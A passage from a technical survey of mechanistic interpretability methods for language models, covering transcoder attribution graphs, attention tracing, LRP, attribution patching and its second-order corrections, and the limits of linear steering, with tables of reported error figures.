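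Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They have no incoming edges, so tracing a computation backward stops at them. One test prompt used scrambled letters to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by intervening in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly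 predicted that the last digit would change, but not always what it would change to. The researchers also held attention patterns at their original values during these interventions, so the tests could not reveal errors caused by freezing attention.

Broader checks gave similar results. The graph's score for how much one feature influences another had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, though this statistic compares rankings, not sizes. The researchers also made the same perturbations in the original model and in its frozen replacement. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means the predicted change is 37 degrees off, which gives a normalised squared error of at least 0.36 even if its length is ideal. Most of the error one layer later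 is therefore in the direction of the change.

These errors compound over further layers. The directions get gradually worse, while the effect on magnitudes can be "catastrophically detrimental". The researchers suspect that this is caused by the lack of working normalisation, which fits the doubling example above. Real normalisation rescales a growing vector to a standard size, while the frozen version lets it keep growing. The graphs are therefore reasonable evidence about which features influence which, but poor at predicting the size of an effect many layers away.

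### Right output, wrong mechanism

Unlike Golden's maps, a transcoder is a trained substitute, so it may compute the right output in a different way from the original model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example. The original model takes the absolute value of each component of its input, using two ReLU units per component. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds the same solution. Olah then repeats one input, with 1 in the first three components and 0 elsewhere, in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that detects this input and outputs the memorised answer. Training rewards sparsity, and this solution uses one active feature instead of three.

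The memorising feature still gives the right output on the repeated input, but it responds wrongly to a change. Suppose it adds up the first three components, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1) it gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1). Raising the first component to 1.1 should change only the first output, but this feature raises all three to 1.1. The difference is visible in the Jacobians. The original's Jacobian is diagonal, since each output depends only on its own input, while the feature's has equal entries throughout the block for those three components.

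This suggested a remedy to Olah, which is to penalise the transcoder during training for the difference between its Jacobian and the original's:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means the sum of the squared entries. Computing whole Jacobians would cost too much, so training compares their products with random vectors instead, which has the same effect on average. In the toy model this removed the memorising feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted.

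Olah describes the work as very preliminary and raises two concerns. A transcoder might exploit the penalty by using features that have large gradients but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable, because real models spread each concept across neurons shared with other concepts, which adds small entries to the Jacobian that an explanation should ignore. A further limit is that the penalty compares tangents at the training inputs, so it directly constrains only responses to tiny changes around them.

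The way cross-layer transcoders are trained may cause the problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations with the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues observed something similar in a real language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them all into layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the researchers acknowledge that it may hide steps the model takes.

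### Putting attention back

Freezing attention records what information moved between tokens but not why. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it traces the answer to that word without explaining why the model attended to it. Because attention is frozen, changing the first "Aunt" to "Doctor" would leave the map's attention weight on "Sally" the same, whether or not the model would still attend to it.

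*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing explanation of attention scores. Before the softmax, an attention score is $x_q^T W x_k$, where $x_q$ is the vector at the position receiving information, $x_k$ is the vector at a position it could receive information from, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. As with the product $x_1x_2$, there is no unique way to divide a pair's contribution between its members, but the method avoids this problem by reporting a single contribution for each pair. It also calculates how much each attention head contributes to each edge of the graph.

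In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded to names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" in these heads made the model suggest generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". On a multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to a wrong option shifted the model's answer.

The Aunt Sally experiment is also direct evidence that freezing attention distorts the response to an intervention. The researchers had to alter roughly 3–10% of all heads to get the effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough. They hypothesize that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. A map with frozen attention leaves out this compensation, so it would overstate the intervention's effect.

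The new method has its own limitations. It explains attention scores but not the final weights, which also depend on the scores at other positions through the softmax. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features but do not stand in for the MLPs. The effects passing through the MLPs are therefore no longer linear, and the explanation may depend more on the particular prompt.

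### The case for freezing

A derivative is not always the better choice. People often want to know how much a classifier's output would change if a word were missing. Leave-one-out measures this directly by removing each word in turn and rerunning the model, which is slow for long texts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) requires less computation. It passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their contributions.

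*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of LRP on BERT, an older 12-layer transformer. CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants, as Golden does, and sends all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the attention weights and traces that half back through a linear approximation of the softmax. The table shows each method's average correlation with leave-one-out on two sets of film reviews, SST (short texts) and IMDB (long texts).

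| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP, attention frozen | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Freezing helped a lot on short texts but hardly at all on long ones. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST. AttnLRP's treatment of attention may be better in early layers. AttnLRP also did slightly better on SST in a different test, which removed many words in order of relevance.

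You et al. attribute much of the difference to the softmax. If several attention scores are large but similar, their weights are also similar, and the local derivative is a poor guide to what removing a word would do. AttnLRP's rule also multiplies each word's share by its raw attention score, so adding the same number to every score changes the relevance assigned to individual words even though the attention weights stay the same. Freezing the attention weights avoids both problems.

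Freezing the attention weights also causes an error when a word is removed, because the softmax would redistribute that word's weight among the remaining words. Suppose every word has the same value vector. Removing a word with a weight of 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, because the other weights increase to sum to 1, but the frozen map predicts that the output falls by a tenth. So even for removals, the exact result on the Swish curve does not extend to attention.

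LRP's relevance scores also depend on the order in which a product is computed. You et al. give the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, with relevance split equally at each multiplication. Multiplying 2 and 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 and 4 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of them to zero makes the product zero. In two simplified attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, AttnLRP's scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and almost none with leave-one-out scores.

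Relevance rules can still improve greatly on plain gradients. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP coefficients instead of gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching. On sentences where GPT-2 Large has to work out which of two people receives something, RelP's estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for gradients. Correlation ignores overall scale, so this is strong evidence that RelP identifies which components matter most on this task, but not that its estimates are the right size.

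## How well does a gradient predict the effect of replacing an activation?

A gradient usually predicts the effect of replacing an activation well for a typical component of a language model, but often predicts it badly for the few components that matter most. In four small models, the median error for a single attention head was 4–7%. For the five heads with the largest effects, errors were often several times higher, and in some cases the gradient predicted almost none of an important component's effect.

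### Measuring an effect and estimating it

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one detail. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" calls for "Mary", and changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the answer. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns one of them with a single activation copied from the other. Let $a$ be the original activation, $a'$ its replacement and $M$ a score such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With $d = a' - a$, the effect is

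$$\Delta = M(a+d) - M(a).$$

Attribution patching estimates it as

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot d.$$

The operating point is therefore $a$, the deviation is $d$, and the error $\Delta - \hat\Delta$ is the remainder.

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component at each token position. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all components. *Attribution Patching* estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up for patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

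Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying an activation from the correct run into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while the reverse tests whether the answer depends on it. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but removing one has no effect. Researchers take the gradient in the run that receives the patch, so reversing the direction also changes the point where the gradient is taken.

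### Components that the gradient misses

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) used attribution patching to estimate every component's effect, then exactly measured the effects of the components with the largest estimates. This corrects overestimates, but a component with a large effect and a small estimate may never be measured. They found two common causes of such misses and addressed them in an improved method, AtP\*.

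The first cause is saturated attention. When only one token's attention score varies, its attention weight is the sigmoid $\sigma(s)$, where $s$ measures how far that score is above the others. At $s = 6$, the weight is 0.998 and its slope is only 0.0025. If a patch lowers $s$ to −2, the weight falls by 0.878, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.020.

Attention computes its scores from a "query" vector at the receiving position and "key" vectors at the positions it could read from. When Kramár and colleagues patch a query or a key, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, the estimate becomes

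$$\hat\Delta = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_k},$$

where $w_k$ and $w'_k$ are the attention weights before and after the patch. In the example this gives the correct fall of 0.878, multiplied by the sensitivity of the score to that weight. Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output through the residual stream and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, which is 90% too low.

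GradDrop, the remedy in AtP\*, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. It then combines the absolute values of the estimates:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat\Delta_\ell|.$$

Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 0.10, which matches the true effect here by coincidence, since GradDrop is meant to keep important components from being missed, not to measure their effects accurately.

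Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, and AtP\* improved on it further. For attention, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax. The method missed only a small minority of components, and it did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages. But the paper evaluates only rankings, so it provides no evidence on how close the estimated effect sizes are to the true ones.

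They also provide a statistical check for missed components. It repeatedly patches random subsets of the unmeasured components. For each component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. It then calculates the smallest upper bound on the effect of any unmeasured component that holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. Users can rely on this bound as long as the effects of components roughly add up when several are patched together.

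### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang take a more general approach, starting from the two-part error mentioned in the first section:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12 d^T H d + \Phi(d),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation, and $\Phi$ is the smaller cubic term. The bound in the section on control engineering assumed the worst curvature in any direction, whereas $d^T H d$ measures the curvature in the direction of the patch, including its sign. From it, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score:

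$$\tilde R = \frac{|d^T H d|}{2|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A score well below 1 means curvature changes the estimate only slightly. When the score is near 1, the curvature term is about as large as the estimate and may reverse its sign.

Adding the same term, $\tfrac12 d^T H d$, to the estimate corrects for curvature. A program can compute this term without the whole Hessian by taking the dot product of the gradient with $d$ and differentiating the result, which gives the Hessian-vector product $Hd$. For large patches, a multi-step version divides $d$ into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each part. If the curvature changes at a rate of at most $L_3$ along the way, the remaining error is at most $L_3|d|^3/(6K^2)$.

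The attention weight shows what can go wrong with both the score and the correction.

| Change in $s$ | True change in weight | Gradient | Reliability score | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | 4.0 | −0.098 | −0.920 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | 3.0 | +3.40 | +0.907 |

Going from 6 to −2, the score correctly flags a very poor estimate, but a single correction step recovers only a ninth of the true change. The curve is too flat at 6 for even its second derivative to predict much of the drop. In the other direction, the gradient estimate is within 5% of the true change, yet its score of 3 wrongly flags it as poor. The correction raises the estimate to 3.40, an impossible change for an attention weight, which lies between 0 and 1.

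The gradient at −2 is accurate by luck. As $s$ rises, the curve steepens and then flattens, and its average slope over the step is close to its starting slope. The first two derivatives at −2 aren't enough to establish this. Because of the same limitation, the score is 4 for both a step from 6 to −2 and a step from 6 to 14, although the gradient's error is 0.859 for the first and 0.017 for the second.

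Zhang and Wang prove that the score tracks the relative error closely when the cubic remainder is small compared with the curvature term. Neither step in the table meets that condition. Checking the condition requires a value for $L_3$, which they estimated by sampling the curvature at three points along each patch. The resulting bound on the remainder held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. Like the sampled constants in the section on control engineering, the estimate of $L_3$ is useful but does not guarantee that the bound holds.

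### Softmax or the rest of the network?

Kramár and colleagues trace many misses to the softmax next to the patched component, while Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the downstream network responds. Much of this disagreement arises because the two papers patch different activations. Those patched by Kramár and colleagues include queries and keys, which go straight into a softmax. Zhang and Wang patch the outputs of attention heads, which come after the head's own softmax, so any nonlinearity must come from later in the network.

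MLP neurons are a harder case. Let $z$ be a neuron's input, $f(z)$ its output and $G$ the function that turns this output into the final score. The curvature with respect to $z$ is

$$G''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2 + G'(f(z))\,f''(z).$$

The term with $G''$ comes from later layers, and the term with $f''$ comes from the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the full curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than $f''$ across three model families, and that the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting estimates with $\tfrac12 f''(z)d^2$ gave errors above 750%, far worse than making no correction.

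This comparison makes local corrections look worse than they should. The formula they test leaves out $G'$, the factor that converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the score, so its scale would be wrong even if all the curvature were local. Their own measurements suggest that the neuron's activation function matters a great deal. Replacing a neuron's input has the same true effect as replacing its output, but in Pythia-2.8B the gradient's median error was 35.4% at the input and 6.2% at the output. The gradient at the output skips the neuron's activation function but still passes through the later layers, so most of the error at the input must come from that function.

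The best remedy therefore depends on where the sharpest bend is. If it is right next to the patched component, recomputing that step exactly takes little compute and works even under saturation. If the bends are spread over many later layers, there is no single step to recompute, so a correction based on the whole network works better.

Other methods, including RelP from the previous section, change how the gradient passes through such steps. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, alters the softmax derivative to remove a "self-repair" term, which Zhang and Wang describe as a source of systematic underestimates. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang report errors for attention heads of 4.4% with plain gradients, 2.9% with AtP\*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with their own correction. The AtP\* figure is uncertain because they had to reimplement the method, and their description of both of its parts differs from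 the original paper's.

### Summing slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients avoids relying on the slope at one point by adding up slopes all the way from $a$ to $a'$:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + td)\cdot d\;dt.$$

This is the identity behind the remainder bound in the section on control engineering. The total is exact because the small changes along a path add up to the difference between its ends. In practice, researchers sample the slope at a limited number of points. For the attention weight, the slopes at $s = 5$, 3, 1 and −1 give −0.890, within 1.4% of the true change. Unlike a gradient taken at one end, the method gives the same size of change in both directions.

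Every smooth path between the same endpoints gives the same total, but when several inputs change, the path determines how much of the total each one gets. For the product $x_1x_2$ from (0, 0) to (2, 3), a straight line gives each input 3. Raising the inputs one at a time gives all 6 to whichever rises second, just as the order mattered for the factorisation in the previous section. These divisions all add up to 6, so the exact total can't be used to tell which is right.

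The estimate also depends on whether the path changes components together or one at a time. Starting from (0, 0), changing only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ has no effect. The correct activation-patching effects are therefore both zero, and using a separate path for each input reproduces them. A joint path gives 3 for each input because it includes their interaction.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, separate paths with ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Activation patching would measure the same effects exactly in 1,024 forward passes, so separate paths are useful as a benchmark but don't save computation. A joint path needs only ten forward and backward passes for all the heads, but it changes them all together, so it doesn't estimate the effect of replacing one head alone.

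The second-order correction has a similar problem. Zhang and Wang describe a version that saves computation by calculating $Hd$ once, with all components moving together, and then taking each component's share. Those shares include interactions between components, which don't contribute to the effect of patching one component alone. For the product above, the shares would again be 3 and 3, when both should be zero.

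### Errors in language models

Zhang and Wang tested these methods on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1), with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In the name task, the model completes a sentence like the one about John and Mary, and the altered prompt swaps the names. In the date task, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. In the factual task, the model predicts the next word of a factual statement. For the last two tasks, the altered prompt replaces one token with a random one.

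The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, dates | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
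| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

The correction works well on names in most models. But on Pythia-410M, where the patches are too large for one step, it more than doubles the error, as it does in the sigmoid example. Using several steps fixes this. GIM did worse than plain gradients in 12 of 13 settings, but it is designed to find the connections in a circuit, not to estimate the effects of individual heads.

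The errors on factual prompts are harder to explain. With enough points, Integrated Gradients along separate paths should converge to the exact effect, yet its error on Gemma-2-2B is about 41%, almost the same as that of the five-step correction. On names in Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% with 10 points to 18.5% with 35. Either the score bends too sharply for 35 points to capture, or the reference measurements and the estimates don't cover quite the same change. Zhang and Wang don't resolve this, so the table is better evidence of which method is more accurate than of how large the gradient's errors are.

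Typical components have much smaller errors. Over all attention heads and prompts, the one-step correction reduced the median error from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper's main result for attention heads is this 72–90% reduction in median error, but readers can infer little from it about the few heads that researchers most want to identify.

The reliability score was a moderately good warning sign. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score did much better once Zhang and Wang set aside the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects.

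Researchers often use these estimates to find circuits, the small groups of components responsible for a behaviour. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranks 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by its gradient estimate, which is 4.4 times too small. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On the date task, the five-step correction raised the share of the top five heads identified correctly from 70% to 83%. The overall rankings barely changed, so the gain came mostly from heads near the top-five cutoff. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction made the estimates worse at identifying the top heads for the name task.

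Attribution patching can work in one model and fail in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on two robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates actions. The estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7, but at only 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions, the gradient predicted effects close to zero in four layers of π0.5 where patching had a clearly negative effect. Excluding the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the failure.

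### Deleting tokens

Liu and colleagues test gradient scores by deleting whole tokens, as the first section described. Multiplying a token's vector by its gradient gives, apart from the sign, the attribution patching estimate for replacing that vector with zeros, so it should suit this test well. Their Jacobian Scopes don't account for the size of the deletion. They score each token's influence on the logit of a chosen word (Semantic Scope), the probabilities of all words (Fisher Scope) or the model's confidence (Temperature Scope).

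The ignored size mattered little for ranking tokens. Liu and colleagues deleted tokens from passages whose final word depends on distant context, and combined the resulting falls in the correct word's log-probability into a single figure. A larger figure means that the method found more important tokens. In Llama-3.2 3B, the figure was 0.23 for random deletions, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients, 1.12 for gradient times input and 1.17 for Fisher Scope. In Qwen2.5 3B, Temperature Scope was best at 1.55, but Semantic Scope scored 1.34, slightly worse than Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which both scored 1.39.

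Integrated Gradients has no obvious advantage in this test, even though its attributions sum exactly to the change in output between an empty baseline and the full prompt. It computes them along a path on which all the tokens fade in together, so the path never passes through the test's inputs, which remove up to a fifth of the tokens and leave the others at full strength.

### Spending the computation on exact measurements

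A second-order correction is worthwhile only if it takes less computation than measuring the effect. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compare the two on the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. They applied the corrections and Integrated Gradients to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. The next table shows results for the name task, with the total error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects.

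| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Measuring the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated Gradients, 8 points | 1.31% | 147 |
| Sample and shift | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0 | 125 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly, partly because a computer can run many measurements in parallel. In another test, where measurements ran in batches of 16 and Hessian-vector products one at a time, each product took about as long as 15 measurements. These timings weaken the case for second-order corrections when exact measurements are easy to batch.

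The "sample and shift" method does better because the gradient's errors on a prompt often have the same sign. It measures the effects of 64 neurons chosen from across the range of estimates, then adds their median error to the estimates for all the other neurons. Next, it measures the effects of the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative; when Zhang and colleagues computed the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error nearly doubled on two of three tasks.

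The same idea can work across prompts, because a component's error often recurs. Corrections learned on 50 prompts reduced the error in the estimated average effects of attention heads by 75–79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models. But on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, they increased the error by 52%. The researchers had again measured mainly the heads with large estimates, and they suspect that a head's errors on those prompts were not representative of its errors on others.

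## How far can an activation be pushed before the effect stops being proportional?

Researchers usually push activations past the point where the effect stops being proportional. In a 2026 study of eight models, adding a steering direction at its usual strength was enough to make the linear prediction fail on most inputs. A push beyond the linear range may still produce the behaviour the researcher wants, but the slope at the starting point doesn't explain why.

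Researchers can study steering like a drug trial, by varying the dose and recording the response. The dose is the multiple $r$ of the steering direction $u$, and the response is the change in some output.

### A radius from three derivatives

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* estimates the largest proportional push from derivatives at the starting point. The response it uses is the model's loss, which falls as the model gives the correct next token more probability. Along the direction $u$, the change in loss is

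$$g(r) = c_1 r + \frac{c_2}{2}r^2 + \frac{c_3}{6}r^3 + \cdots$$

Here $c_1$ is the slope, $c_2$ the curvature and $c_3$ the rate at which the curvature changes, all at $r = 0$. Each takes about one pass of automatic differentiation to compute. The linear account keeps only $c_1 r$. To find where the next two terms could reach a fraction $t$ of it, set

$$\frac{|c_2|}{2}r^2 + \frac{|c_3|}{6}r^3 = t|c_1|r.$$

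Dividing by $r$ and multiplying by 6 gives $|c_3|r^2 + 3|c_2|r - 6t|c_1| = 0$, whose positive solution is

$$r = \frac{-3|c_2| + \sqrt{9c_2^2 + 24t|c_1||c_3|}}{2|c_3|}.$$

When $c_3$ is zero, the radius is $2t|c_1|/|c_2|$. This has the same form as the bound in the section on control engineering, but it uses the curvature at one point instead of the worst curvature in a region.

For Swish at 2, the derivatives are $c_1 = 1.091$, $c_2 = 0.050$ and $c_3 = -0.162$. With a tolerance of 10%,

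$$r = \frac{-0.150 + \sqrt{0.0225 + 0.424}}{0.324} = 1.60.$$

The next table compares the tolerance with the actual error at the radius, measured in the direction where the error is larger. The last row is the attention weight $\sigma(s)$ from the previous section.

| Operating point | Tolerance | Radius from the formula | Actual error there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish at 2 | 10% | 1.60 | 13% |
| Swish at 2 | 50% | 4.05 | 55% |
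| Swish at −4 | 10% | 0.31 | 10% |
| Swish at −4 | 50% | 1.37 | 45% |
| Attention weight at $s = 6$ | 50% | 0.80 | 52% |

The formula does well on these curves, but in three of the five rows the error exceeds the tolerance because the formula leaves out the fourth and higher derivatives. To guarantee the tolerance, the formula would need an extra term, $Mr^4/24$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the fourth derivative anywhere along the push. The derivatives at the starting point do not determine $M$, so the radius only estimates where the linear account fails and does not guarantee that it holds up to there. The radius can also be too small, because the formula adds the sizes of the quadratic and cubic terms even when they have opposite signs and partly cancel.

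### The radius in language models

The study tested the formula on eight models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters: three Qwen 2.5 models, two Pythia models, Gemma-2-2B and two versions of Mamba, which is not a transformer. It used 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding directions, with random directions as a check. For each direction and input, it compared the formula's radius with the measured radius, which is the largest push at which the response still passed a linearity test.

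Among the examples that gave a clear enough measurement, the correlation between the two radii ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model. The formula can therefore help tell fragile directions from sturdier ones, but a correlation does not show that the radii are the right size.

Steering papers often multiply a direction by 1 and add it to the activation. At that strength, the linearity test failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method, and the failure rate ranged from 52% to 100% across 43 combinations. Including all eight models lowered the median to 89.2% and the minimum to 38.8%. A multiplier of 1 gives a larger push when the direction is longer, so these figures describe common practice rather than the effect of moving a standard distance in activation space.

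Attribution patching failed in the same way. Across three model families, it captured only 23–47% of the true effect at a multiplier of 1, in every model and layer combination with a clean enough signal. These errors are far larger than the median errors of 4–7% that Zhang and Wang found for single attention heads, probably in part because a steering direction can move the whole residual stream much further than replacing one head's output does. The choice of output may also contribute to the difference.

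### Curvature from the loss and from the network

A loss can curve even when the network's logits change in proportion to the push. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens whose logits start equal, and each unit of push raises the correct token's lead by 1. After a push of size $r$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-r})$, with $c_1 = -0.5$, $c_2 = 0.25$ and $c_3 = 0$. At a tolerance of 50%, the radius is 2, although a linear prediction of the logits would be exact at any distance.

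Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, separate these two sources of curvature. For one input, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activation is

$$J^T H_{\text{loss}} J + \sum_j \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_j}\,\nabla^2 z_j,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian from the activation to the logits $z_j$, and $H_{\text{loss}}$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits. The first term would remain if the network after the activation were exactly linear. Only the second depends on the network's own curvature. Azizi and colleagues describe the first term as typically dominant. If that also holds in the models of the radius study, some of its failures come from the loss function, and a linear prediction of the logits might survive a larger push.

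Curvature also differs greatly between directions. Azizi and colleagues estimated the strongest and weakest curvatures in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, testing four behaviours at three layers in each model. Across these 36 settings, the strongest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the weakest that their method found. A typical steering vector had only 1–5% of its squared length in the 15 most curved directions. Removing that part leaves a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is above 0.97.

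They report that the removal cuts curvature along the vector by a median factor of 4, but this factor is the ratio of the largest curvature in any direction to the largest in the remaining directions. It therefore compares upper limits on the curvature along the vector. If 5% of a vector's squared length lies in directions with four times the curvature of any other, the upper limit for the whole vector is only 1.15 times the limit after removal. The radius may therefore grow much less than fourfold.

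Normalisation is a simpler reason why pushing an activation further can have diminishing returns. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested whether seven language models store four concepts in the angle or the length of their activations. Classifiers trained on activations scaled to a standard length did almost as well as those trained on the originals, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. The concepts therefore depend mainly on the angle, which does not change in proportion to the size of the added vector.

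If an activation of length $R$ is pushed a distance $r$ at right angles to its original direction, its component along the push is $r/\sqrt{R^2 + r^2}$ after normalisation to unit length. This component is 0.10 for a push of $0.1R$, 0.71 for a push of $R$ and 0.89 for a push of $2R$. Doubling the push from $R$ to $2R$ increases the component by only about a quarter, even before any other nonlinear step.

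### Pushes that work without a linear explanation

The radius study also used its formula to choose how hard to push, and this failed on one task. The task, an unlearning benchmark, requires a model to lose specific dangerous knowledge while keeping its general abilities above a set floor. The standard method succeeds by pushing along ten "forget" directions with a large fixed multiplier. At every tolerance, replacing this multiplier with the radius left the model with more of the dangerous knowledge and lowered its general abilities below the floor. The study doesn't explain the loss of ability, which is odd because a gentler push along the same directions should do less damage.

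The successful multiplier was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. Much larger multipliers, from 25 to 430 times the radius, also pushed general abilities below the floor. The range of strengths that worked therefore lay beyond the radius, and the formula gave no way to find it.

A push can therefore work without the linear account explaining why. Trying a push at a given strength and measuring the result, including side effects, is enough to show whether it works. Showing that the linear account explains the result also takes evidence that it follows from the slope at the starting point. A successful push at 50 times the radius doesn't provide that evidence, and a push well inside the radius may be predictable but too weak to be useful. The study proposes that steering papers report the radius next to each strength they use, so that readers can tell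 whether a push is within the range where the linear account holds.

The formula did better at avoiding steering that is too strong. The study tested this on 45 prompts by steering a chat model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. According to one AI judge, strengths based on the radius beat the strongest fixed multiplier on both effect and coherence for 37 prompts. But the count was 21 with a smaller judge model and 29 with the steered model itself as judge, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

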